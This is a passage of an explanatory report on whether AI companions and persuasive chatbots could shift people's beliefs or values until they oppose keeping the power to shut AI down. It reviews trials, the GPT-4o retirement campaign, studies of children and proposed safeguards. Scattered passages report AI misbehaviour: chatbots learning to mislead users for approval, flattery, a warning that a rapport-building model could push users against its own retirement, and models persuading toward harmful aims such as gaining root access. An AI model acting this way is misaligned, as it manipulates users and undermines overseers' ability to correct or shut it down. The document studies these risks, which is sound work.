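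Nobody has publicly tried very hard to raise the limit. The method of drafting 12 replies and picking the best could choose only among replies written under one set of instructions, and its designers think a less restricted version would probably work better. They also trained it on how much people's opinions changed right after a conversation. A company that kept in touch with its users could reward a model for what they still believed, or did, a year later, which is the harder kind of training that Barnes described. A 14-minute experiment cannot show whether open vigilance would still protect people against an adviser who has been right for years.

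## Whether long relationships with AI change what people value

The main randomised trials of repeated chatbot use have lasted three or four weeks. They found that a friendly or flattering chatbot can make people more attached to it, readier to ask it for advice and more inclined to think that AI is conscious. Their main outcomes did not include people's values, so they test only some of the steps by which a long relationship with AI might weaken people's will to resist it. Studies of ordinary users can cover longer periods, but it is hard to separate the effects of AI from differences that already existed between users.

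### Why lonely users prove little

Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 200 of whom are lonely, and AI companions have no effect on loneliness. Half of the lonely people get a companion, and so do 100 of the other 800. A survey would find that 50 per cent of companion users are lonely, compared with 12.5 per cent of everyone else. This difference arises because lonely people were more likely to get a companion, which researchers call selection, but it could be mistaken for evidence that companions cause loneliness.

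If researchers instead tossed a coin to decide who got a companion, each group would have about 500 people, about 100 of them lonely. Any large difference between the groups later would probably come from the companions. Selection affects studies of values too. People who already think of AI as a kind of person may be the most likely to want one as a friend, so companion users who oppose shutting AI systems down may have held that view before they downloaded the app.

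In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots most intensively at the start tended to confide in them more a year later and to use them more for companionship. In the second survey, heavier users tended to spend less time with other people in person and to have lower well-being. But these measurements all came from the same survey, so people may have turned to the chatbot after losing friends or becoming unhappy. The 63 per cent who did not complete the second survey may also have differed from those who did.

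These relationships changed only modestly over a year of use. Of the 331 people who were still using chatbots, 173 had described some form of companionship in the first survey and 217 did so in the second. The share who described a romantic or intimate partner rose only slightly, from 3.3 to 3.6 per cent. A quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI, which gives some support to the view that people tire of their AI companions.

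### Four weeks of daily conversation

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured attachment through emotional dependence, which covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

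Dependence was low after the first week, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice ended the month slightly less dependent and less lonely than those who used text. Discussing personal topics made people slightly lonelier but also slightly less dependent than choosing topics freely did.

The participants who talked to ChatGPT longest each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is the trial's best-known result, but it has the selection problem, because participants chose how long to talk. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, and Fang and colleagues note that the season could explain this. The average participant spent only about two and a half hours with ChatGPT in total, while someone who talks to an AI companion for half an hour a day spends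 three and a half hours in a week.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial that varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. The researchers made five versions of one openly available model using a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity in larger or smaller amounts to change its behaviour. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults to a version, and each person talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

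On scales from 0 to 100, people who talked to the warm versions felt about 10 points better understood than those who talked to the cold ones, and about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They also found the chatbot 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness when conversations ended grew over the same period, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction.

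About 23 per cent of individual participants showed this pattern. Some would have done so by chance, because anyone's ratings go up and down, so the comparison between groups is more informative. For every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, about one more developed the pattern than would have otherwise.

People given the warm versions also ended the month about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. That is close to a change in preference, and because people were randomly assigned, it is unlikely that this group wanted companionship more from the start. The researchers set the chatbot's manner, so the trial does not show that a company's training would produce a similarly warm one. Even so, the most effective version was only moderately warm, and the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the unmodified model to that level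 of warmth.

Other results suggest limits. The warmest version put people off, and letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. Amodei's forecast of "brainwashing" relied on models that had learned about a person over months or years, and this trial so far gives little support to that part of the forecast. People may also keep returning to an AI for reasons unrelated to friendship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

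### Coming to believe that AI is conscious

After a month in the British trial, people who had talked to the warm versions were 11 points more inclined to say that AI in general seems conscious, and about 5 points more inclined to believe that it is. This is the trial's most relevant result for the shutdown law. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, a warm version had no detectable effect a month later on the belief that AI is conscious.

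A voter could turn against the shutdown law this way without any change in her values. If she has always thought it wrong to kill a conscious being, and comes to believe that AI systems are conscious, her old principle applies to them. This would not be value corruption. It would not quite be false reassurance either, because she might know exactly what the AI systems were doing and still think it wrong to switch them off.

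She might also be right that AI is conscious, but a warm manner is poor evidence for it. The researchers made all five versions from the same model and changed only how strongly each one sought a relationship. Most participants still did not believe that AI is conscious, and a 5-point shift in that belief may not change how anyone votes.

### Preferring an AI that agrees

Friends might notice a person's views changing, so it matters whether she still talks to them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an AI that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

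By the end, people with the agreeable AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask their close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people with the neutral AI. People with the agreeable AI were a little less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. However, they spent as much time with other people as before, and they showed no less intellectual humility than those with the neutral AI.

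In another experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 55 per cent chose to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave objective advice. If a company let its users choose, many would therefore pick the AI that comes closest to replacing their friends as a source of advice.

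### What people hand over in real conversations

The participants in these trials talked to chatbots because researchers asked them to. *Who's in Charge?* examines how people use AI by their own choice, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic researchers and their colleagues had AI models rate each conversation for the risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For value judgments and actions, the ratings depended on how far users let Claude decide for them.

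In about 1 conversation in 1,300, Claude confirmed a delusion, invented information or did something similarly serious. Severe cases involving value judgments or actions, such as a user who said she trusted only the AI's ethical guidance, were rarer, but each type occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

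These rates are per conversation, but the value-change argument is about people. If the severe cases involving beliefs were spread evenly, someone who had one conversation a day would have about a 24 per cent chance of at least one such conversation in a year. The cases are more likely to be concentrated among a few people. The researchers could not tell, because they looked at each conversation separately to protect privacy.

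The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of these beliefs concerned AI consciousness and abuse by AI companies. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted on the AI's advice in a way that did not seem to reflect their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. They found no cases of the AI distorting a user's moral judgment.

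That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm during the same conversation, and a person whose values had really changed would have nothing to complain about. But the moral questions people brought to Claude mostly had little to do with politics. They typically asked whether they or someone they knew had behaved badly, and they rarely disputed the answer. A few users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, while others made it call them "Master".

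A company could detect only some of this from users' ratings. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs got more approval than average, presumably because the users were pleased with what they thought they had learned, while conversations that led to actions they regretted got less. Anthropic's training does not seem to have made the problem much worse. The replies that a standard scoring model used in training scored highest were about as likely as others to make the user's judgments for them.

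The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least a moderate risk rose over that year. This may be because people became more dependent on AI, but they may also have become more willing to confide in it, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

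An AI system can also influence people who never ask for its opinion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people replied to a social media post. Some used a writing assistant set up to suggest text for one side of the argument, and a control group wrote alone. The assistant's slant affected both what people wrote and the views they held afterwards.

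*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) helps to explain this result, using interviews with 19 participants and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them replaced some of the work of thinking up ideas. The writers did not notice any influence and felt fully in control, because they could always edit the final text.

People often do not use that freedom. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a study in which 1,501 British adults gave their views on political questions and an AI wrote paragraphs meant to express those views. The researchers asked participants to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed only 23 per cent of the paragraphs, mostly in small ways. Many paragraphs may have been accurate enough to leave alone.

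These experiments measured opinions after brief use, so they don't show how years of AI-assisted email would affect someone's values. But writing assistants could weaken opposition to AI without changing anyone's mind. If officials asked for comments on repealing the shutdown law, and most people sent AI-assisted drafts that were slightly more favorable to AI than their own views, the public would look less opposed than it was.

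### What the studies measured

| Study | Length of contact | Random assignment | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | To text or voice, and to a topic | Attachment, loneliness, socialising |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | To warmer or colder versions | Attachment, reliance, well-being, beliefs about AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | To an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or none | Reliance, satisfaction with social life |
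| Zhang and colleagues | About a year | None | Companionship, self-disclosure, well-being |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Single conversations | None | Signs of distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions |
| *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* | One writing task | To an assistant on one side, or none | Opinion |

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports the experiment that came closest to measuring values, but it involved only short conversations. To test the effect of long relationships directly, researchers could give a randomly chosen group an AI companion for a year or more and compare them with people who had none. They would ask both groups about their principles, including whether people should be able to shut down a harmful AI system, and about cases the companion had never discussed.

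### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

No trial has tested what users attached to an AI do when someone tries to switch it off, but OpenAI provided a real case. On 7 August 2025, the company replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the older model. Users protested on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

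OpenAI gave in within days and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman then promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement (TechBriefly, 2026). In September the company confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Users objected to this too.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that campaigners planned demonstrations at the company's headquarters, and razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o* reported that more than 22,000 people had signed a petition. OpenAI retired the model on schedule. Business and education customers kept limited access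 until 3 April, and software developers could still use some versions.

The number of people involved depends on what counts as taking part. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and March 2026. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so 0.1 per cent would be several hundred thousand people, far more than posted or signed. That percentage understates how popular the model was among people who could choose it, because most users did not pay and had lost access in August.

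Attachment was a common motive but not the only one. Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days and found attachment in about 27 per cent and dependence on GPT-4o for work in about 13 per cent. Wu found that 40 per cent of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping the model. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29 per cent mentioned users' rights and 28 per cent mentioned the lack of an equal replacement, with up to two reasons counted per post. Wu sorted the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model. Both sets of posts come from people who chose to campaign in public, so neither study shows how typical users felt.

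### Attachment or customer protest

Some of the facts fit the worry about control. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. The OpenAI researcher roon wrote in November that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". Users therefore kept GPT-4o available for six months even though OpenAI had some safety reasons to replace it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional rapport can influence its users to oppose its retirement. Public posts can't confirm that GPT-4o did this, because they rarely include what it said to the users.

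The campaign's petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), included a demand that OpenAI release the model openly, which would have been irreversible because nobody could have recalled every copy. It also described "morally relevant bonds" between users and models, and listed "companions" among its signatories. The campaigners sound like the voters who came to see shutting down an AI system as cruel.

Much of the campaign, though, was familiar customer protest. Another petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, argued that paying customers should choose which model they use. The movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) said the resistance went beyond ordinary consumer dissatisfaction, but one of its main complaints was that OpenAI had broken its promises. Lai compares the protests to earlier ones against Facebook and Reddit, and argues that the loss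 of choice turned private complaints into a collective campaign. In one sense, these users wanted more human control over AI, because they wanted to choose the model themselves instead of leaving that choice to a company.

The campaign shows that attachment can lead people to defend a particular AI system, and that a company may give in to them for a while. It is not evidence that their values changed, because people who had always valued loyalty to friends could have joined it for that reason. We also do not know how many campaigners would still have defended GPT-4o if it had been clearly dangerous.

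OpenAI did eventually retire the model, which is some evidence that it kept control. But it had six months to move people to other models, which it made warmer in response to their complaints. By the time it withdrew the model in February, few people still used it. A company that discovered a serious danger in its most popular model might have only days to act, and its users would be as attached as OpenAI's were in August.

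## Whether children raised with AI companions will accept AI authority

Unlike the people who campaigned for GPT-4o, children born now will have no memory of life before chatbots. In the generational form of the value-change argument, the next generation never comes to want limits on AI, so AI systems don't have to change any adult's mind. The voters who created the shutdown power could keep their convictions until they died, but they would still lose the law once enough younger voters, raised with AI companions, had replaced them.

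This would take a long time. Suppose people vote from 18 to 83, every age group is the same size, and 66 per cent of voters support the law. After fifteen years, new voters would have replaced 15 of the 65 age groups, or about 23 per cent of the electorate. If all of them opposed the law and nobody else changed their mind, about 51 per cent of voters would still support it. After thirty years, support would fall below half if fewer than about 31 per cent of the new voters were in favour. Ministers and senior engineers are usually well over 18, so replacing them would take longer still. Unless the original majority was narrow, a repeal within fifteen years would therefore also require some existing voters to change their minds.

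### Value drift over generations

Values usually shift from one generation to the next, a form of what writers on AI call value drift. Christiano considers it the most obvious and important way the strategy-stealing assumption has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the distant future had no clear way to act on them. But one who expected later generations to be wiser, and wanted them to have whatever they chose, only needed to stop his own society from doing anything rash.

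Christiano's view is closer to the second noble's. His values came from many generations that each gave way to the next, and he is inclined to do the same for his successors. He could easily have been born one of them, so he sympathises with them more readily than with AI. Because he thinks he is more right than his ancestors were, he is also open to the idea that his descendants will be more right than he is. He roughly estimates that he worries about this kind of drift perhaps a tenth as much as about other kinds.

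Another, smaller reason he gives is that machines may be making most decisions within about 60 years, which would make handing over to a new generation optional. That won't comfort anyone who worries that people will hand decisions to machines too willingly.

Christiano makes an exception for changes far outside past experience. If AI develops more slowly than he expects, genetic engineering could substantially alter what people want, or technology and culture could interact to cause equally alien changes. He would be less happy about such drift, though he isn't sure what he would conclude after more thought.

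Much depends on whether AI companions fall under the exception. Children have always learned values from people outside the family, and later from books and television, which people also made. An AI companion is a bigger departure because it composes its own replies for one child, at any hour. Christiano's sympathy for his successors seems easiest to justify when nobody has designed their upbringing to suit a product.

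The generational case also fits awkwardly with the definition of value corruption, because the definition requires a change that the person would have rejected beforehand, and a girl who has never cared whether people control AI has no earlier view to consult. Her parents may be appalled, but the first noble would also have been appalled by most of what his descendants believe, so their reaction doesn't by itself show that her values were corrupted. The other half of the definition, which asks whether she endorses the way she came by her views, fits better. As an adult, she might not endorse it if she learned that a company had trained her childhood companion to keep her attached to it.

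### What children use AI for

Common Sense Media, which studies and campaigns on children's use of technology, surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). It found that 86 per cent used AI and 24 per cent used it daily, but these figures include the use of AI summaries in search results. Two-thirds had used a chatbot.

The survey also asked whom children would turn to first, given a choice between a trusted adult, a friend, an AI chatbot, someone else or no one. This comes closer to measuring authority than a count of users does.

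| Subject | A trusted adult first | An AI chatbot first |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 58% | 23% |
| Health or body | 73% | 12% |
| Feelings or personal problems | 56% | 5% |
| Decisions about their future | 75% | 5% |

Children mostly prefer AI for questions that have a correct answer. Very few put it first for feelings or the future, the two subjects closest to values. Daily users rely on it more, and 27 per cent of them would take a health question to a chatbot before anyone else. A quarter of those who had discussed their feelings with AI, or about 8 per cent of all the children, said they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people did.

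Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions vary widely with the survey's wording. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported widespread use among 13- to 17-year-olds. According to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, 72 per cent had used a companion, 52 per cent did so at least a few times a month and 13 per cent did so daily. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters" and told respondents to leave out homework helpers, but Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) notes that it included general tools such as ChatGPT. Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, still wondered whether some respondents had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, according to Education Week (2025).

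A few months later, the Pew Research Center asked 1,458 American teenagers about specific uses instead. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report that 16 per cent had ever used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice. According to the newsletter Ben's Bites, Pew also found that 9 per cent used Character.AI and 59 per cent used ChatGPT. The lower figures are probably a better guide to how many teenagers treat AI as a friend, because Pew's questions left less room for confusion.

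British figures are similar. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reports in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) that 56 per cent of children aged 8 to 17 used AI and 11 per cent had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". In a survey by Internet Matters (2025), 23 per cent of British children who had used a chatbot had asked one for advice.

### Whether children defer to machines

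A child can ask a chatbot for help without accepting its authority. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, describes a theory of cultural evolution in which people inherit their values rather than work them out, using a few simple biases to choose whom to copy. If children copy whoever is most numerous or seems most competent, they could come to copy machines.

In the Asch task, which tests conformity, a person makes an easy visual judgment after the rest of the group has given an obviously wrong answer. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) found in *Children conform, adults resist* that adults conformed to human peers but not to a group of robots, while children aged 7 to 9 did conform to the robots.

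Young children also conform to one another, but less as they get older. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* cites an experiment in which 85 per cent of children aged 3 to 5 deferred to a majority of their classmates, compared with 42 per cent of those aged 6 to 8. In another experiment, children repeated a wrong answer given by a group of adults, but went back to relying on what they saw when they needed the right length to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. Apparent deference may therefore be politeness, which children drop when something depends on the answer.

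Children may exaggerate their deference. In *Who will you imitate?*, a study of a game played with a robot at school, most children said they had imitated the robot, but video showed they had done so less than they claimed. The researchers suspected the children had chosen the answer they thought was right. Surveys that ask children how much they trust AI could have the same problem.

Competence seems to matter to children from an early age. In one experiment from *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, children aged 4 to 6 preferred to ask a voice assistant science questions rather than ask another child. They also trusted the assistant's explanations more, which may have been sensible because a voice assistant is usually a better source on science than a young child. But they did so even when the explanations were circular, and either didn't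 notice the circularity or didn't mind it.

Children learn to withhold trust from people who get things wrong. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* describes a field study in which strangers tried to get children aged 3 to 6 to leave with them. Most of the 5- and 6-year-olds refused when the stranger's information was inaccurate, and accuracy affected them more than it did the younger children. This ability protects a child from a toy that makes obvious mistakes, but much less from an AI tutor that is right whenever she can check. It might also lead her to trust that tutor on moral questions.

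A child's trust may also depend on what she thinks the machine is. *The Minds That Matter* reports that children saw robots described as having a "mind" as intelligent and worth learning from, and robots described as having a "heart" as kind. The descriptions also affected which robots the children wanted to befriend. Companies therefore have some control over whether a child sees an AI system as a teacher or a friend, and they could present a companion as both.

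In the most direct recent test of authority, *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 secondary school students worked on a geometry problem with a talking robot. After all of them had produced evidence for the correct solution, the robot proposed a wrong one and argued for it. Three students gave in at once, eleven gave in after a debate, and eight held out. The students' uncertainty and their trust in the robot's information seemed to rise together until they gave in.

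With so few students, the true share who would give in could be anywhere from about 43 to 80 per cent. The robot was also the only persuader, so we can't tell whether a confident classmate would have persuaded as many of them. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for later research, that students who use chatbots more often may resist less. A student can also pick up a false belief about triangles from a robot's bad proof without deciding that robots should settle arguments.

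### Age, period and cohort

Suppose a survey finds that 15-year-olds are more willing than 40-year-olds to let an AI system overrule a person. This could be an age effect, meaning they will grow out of it, as children grow out of conforming to their classmates. It could also be a cohort effect, meaning that growing up with AI has changed their attitudes permanently. A period effect is a change that reaches people of all ages at about the same time, such as a scandal that makes everyone warier of AI. The argument that children raised with AI will still accept its authority as adults depends on a cohort effect, which researchers can't distinguish from an age effect with a single survey.

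Repeating the survey can't fully separate the effect of when people were born from the effects of their age and the current year. For example, support for AI authority might be one percentage point lower for each extra year of age in any given year, and rise by one point a year at every age. One explanation is that each birth year is one point more supportive than the one before, and people never change their minds. Another is that everyone loses a point with each birthday but gains one each year because AI keeps getting better. Both would produce the same numbers, even if researchers followed the same people for decades, because a person's age is always the current year minus their birth year.

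The two explanations lead to different predictions only when conditions change. If AI stopped improving, today's teenagers would keep their views under the first explanation, but would lose a point a year from then on under the second. A long randomised trial of AI companions could help to settle which is right sooner, but researchers who suspected lasting harm could hardly justify running one on children.

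Current studies are far from settling whether children raised with AI companions will accept AI authority. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey with new children each time, so the survey will show how childhood changes but not how the individual children turn out. Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives* (2026) revisits the same children every year, but it replaces them when they turn 18, the age at which British citizens can vote in every national election. It also has only 17 participants, according to Ofcom's *Children's Media Use and Attitudes* (2026).

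None of the children in these surveys have had modern chatbots since birth, either. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the 17-year-olds in Common Sense Media's survey were 13 or 14, and the youngest children were at least 5. The generational argument is about children born since then, who are under four and too young to answer a questionnaire.

The surveys do show that AI use has changed too fast for differences between generations to explain. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports that in Pew's surveys the share of American teenagers who had used a chatbot for schoolwork rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 54 per cent. The earlier question covered only ChatGPT, which accounts for some of the rise, but most of the teenagers in the second survey were already teenagers during the first.

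Adults are also turning to AI for conversation. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) found that 54 per cent of British adults used AI tools, and 79 per cent of those aged 16 to 24. Among AI users aged 25 to 34, 19 per cent used it for conversation. The figure among children who use AI is about 20 per cent, although the questions were worded differently. People who were adults before chatbots existed therefore seem about as ready to talk to one as children are, which looks more like a period effect than a generational one.

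In *Nearly half of teens use AI chatbots at least once a week*, the market research firm EMARKETER expects teenagers' use of chatbots to become standard for young adults. That is plausible for homework and searching, but it is a much bigger step to assume that a habit of asking AI for help will turn into a belief that AI should be in charge.

### Distrust among the young

Many young people are already wary of AI. In Ofcom's survey, 43 per cent of teenage AI users said they would trust a news article less if AI had written it, while 40 per cent would trust it at least as much as one by a human. Pew found that 47 per cent of American teenagers thought AI would do worse than people at making hiring decisions, and only 15 per cent thought it would do better. But slightly more expected AI to do better than worse at teaching, which matters here because teachers have more authority over children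 than almost anyone outside the family.

Teenagers were also more likely to tell Pew that AI would be bad for society over the next 20 years (26 per cent) than that it would be bad for them personally (15 per cent). About a third of those who were pessimistic about society mentioned overreliance or the loss of critical thinking and creativity. These teenagers object to something close to what the value-change argument predicts.

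Familiarity may add to such doubts. Our Safer Schools (2026) reports that 56 per cent of British children aged 13 to 15 felt confident they could spot AI-generated content, compared with 47 per cent of those aged 16 and 17, who generally use AI more. The older teenagers may have been fooled more often. People who grow up with a technology can also become better than their elders at spotting deception on it. Ofcom found that 88 per cent of social media users aged 16 to 24 recognised a fake profile, the highest share of any age group.

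But in Common Sense Media's survey, the children who used AI most were the most optimistic about its effects on their lives, though this may be because optimists use it more. Only 35 per cent of the children said AI can't tell true things from false ones, the answer the survey counted as correct. Children who disagreed may have known that chatbots often catch mistakes, so this result probably overstates how many are naive.

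Distrust also matters only if people act on it. A teenager can complain that everyone relies on AI too much and still use it for her essay. These answers are about use, trust and expectations, so they are weak evidence of whether teenagers think people should keep the power to shut AI systems down.

### Rules for minors

Lawmakers have mostly responded to a different danger, teenage suicide. Lawsuits have linked Character.AI's chatbots to teenagers' suicides, and Robb notes that the company ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025. Common Sense Media backed a bill to ban AI companions for minors altogether, according to a press release republished by CHC, a children's health organisation.

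California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, allows AI companions but regulates them. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from her, and must remind her at least every three hours that she is talking to an AI and should take a break. A child who chats for half an hour before bed would probably never see the reminder. A child who did see it would most likely already know that she was talking to an AI, and people can become attached to an AI without mistaking it for a person.

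The GUARD Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in October 2025, would go further by requiring companies to verify users' ages and forbidding them to offer AI companions to anyone under 18. A ban could weaken the generational argument by keeping children from becoming attached to AI. Its effect would depend on what counted as a companion. Far more American teenagers use ChatGPT than Character.AI, so a ban limited to companion apps would leave most of their conversations with AI untouched, including tutoring, where they are most willing to accept that AI does better than people. The ban would also stop applying at 18, and adults in the four-week trials became attached too.

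China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services come closest to addressing values. Its internet regulator published a draft in December 2025 that required services to get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor, and to send reminders to anyone who used them for more than two hours without a break. The draft also barred companies from designing products to replace social contact or control users psychologically. These provisions deal with dependence, as the American ones do, but the draft also required companies to train their systems on data consistent with "core socialist values". Under that rule, a child's companion might be very good at encouraging her to accept the authority of the state, even if it never encouraged her to accept the authority of AI.

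## Whether human judgment can be protected

Proposals to protect people from manipulation would change the AI systems, the way their messages reach people, the people who read them, or the institutions that make decisions. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes listed four options: avoid building very persuasive AI or limit the time people spend with it, identify manipulative systems and ban or label them, give people AI filters for what they read, and teach people to resist. She was most hopeful about identifying manipulative systems and about filters. She thought it would be hard to hold back persuasive AI because everyone was so excited about building powerful AI, and she doubted that teaching people to resist would scale well.

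### Changing what developers reward

Barnes advised developers not to train models on naive customer feedback, meaning users' ratings taken at face value. Later experiments supported this advice, since a chatbot trained on simulated users' approval learned to mislead them. Developers could instead pay experts to check whether each answer is correct, but this is much more expensive because the checkers must know the subject, whereas any user can say whether an explanation persuaded them.

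A commenter on Barnes's essay expected this gap to be widest in philosophy, where there is no reliable test for a bad argument. Paying experts would therefore help least with the kind of argument most likely to end opposition to AI, such as the argument that people have no right to shut down other minds.

Better training signals would remove one incentive for AI to manipulate people, but not its ability to do so. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, argues that every improvement in language and reasoning also makes AI better at influencing people, even if nobody trains it to manipulate.

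A ban on persuasive AI would go further. In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside think a ban would have serious drawbacks because almost anything can persuade. They give the example of the Thai government, which supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope of improving foreigners' opinion of Thailand. A ban that covered every form of persuasion would rule out a large share of useful AI, while a narrower one would leave loopholes.

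Developers could also try to make AI systems truthful. A narrow standard would forbid statements that the system could have recognised as probably false. An AI companion could meet that standard while mentioning every clumsy attempt to regulate AI and never a successful one. A broad standard would also forbid misleading people with true statements, which is closer to what we want but harder to enforce.

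Burtell and Woodside distinguish a truthful system from an honest one, whose statements match its own beliefs. Rewarding honesty can backfire, because a system may come to believe convenient falsehoods, or its beliefs may become harder for testers to read.

The persuasion experiments suggest that a truthfulness standard would make models much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but might leave them about as persuasive on policy. It would help more against false reassurance, which depends on false beliefs, than against a gradual change in values.

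### Testing for manipulation before release

A developer or regulator could test whether a model manipulates people before releasing it. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, tested how readily models try to persuade when asked. In each conversation, they gave a model one of 600 topics and had it talk to a second AI playing the user, while a third judged whether the model had attempted persuasion. The topics ranged from the merits of cake to kidnapping. One group, about undermining control, included statements such as "You should grant me root access to the system."

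Many leading models attempted harmful persuasion when tested. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, did so in around 30 per cent of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. After the researchers told Google about the results for its Gemini 2.5 model, a later version attempted persuasion on extreme topics less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points. Testing can therefore lead a company to change a model fairly quickly.

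But after the researchers retrained GPT-4o on harmful examples, it almost never refused. A model that passes before release may therefore fail after someone modifies it. The test also covers only requested persuasion, whereas the value-change argument is mostly about systems that influence users without being asked.

In *Design Sketches* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes a "flip test" for bias that users did not request. Testers give a model two versions of the same case that differ only in who stands to benefit. For example, they could ask about a bill that restricts the model's own developer, then about an identical bill that restricts a rival. If the model finds many more faults in the first bill, it is biased towards its developer. The test would not detect a model that opposed restrictions on all AI equally.

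Slow effects are the hardest to test for. In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt calls for independent evaluations that combine simulated users with large studies of real people. Simulations would cover short-term effects and let even evaluators with no users of their own compare models. A commenter objected that a good simulation of how AI affects people would also be a good tool for learning how to affect them. One reply was that large companies gain little from such a tool because they can already experiment on their users.

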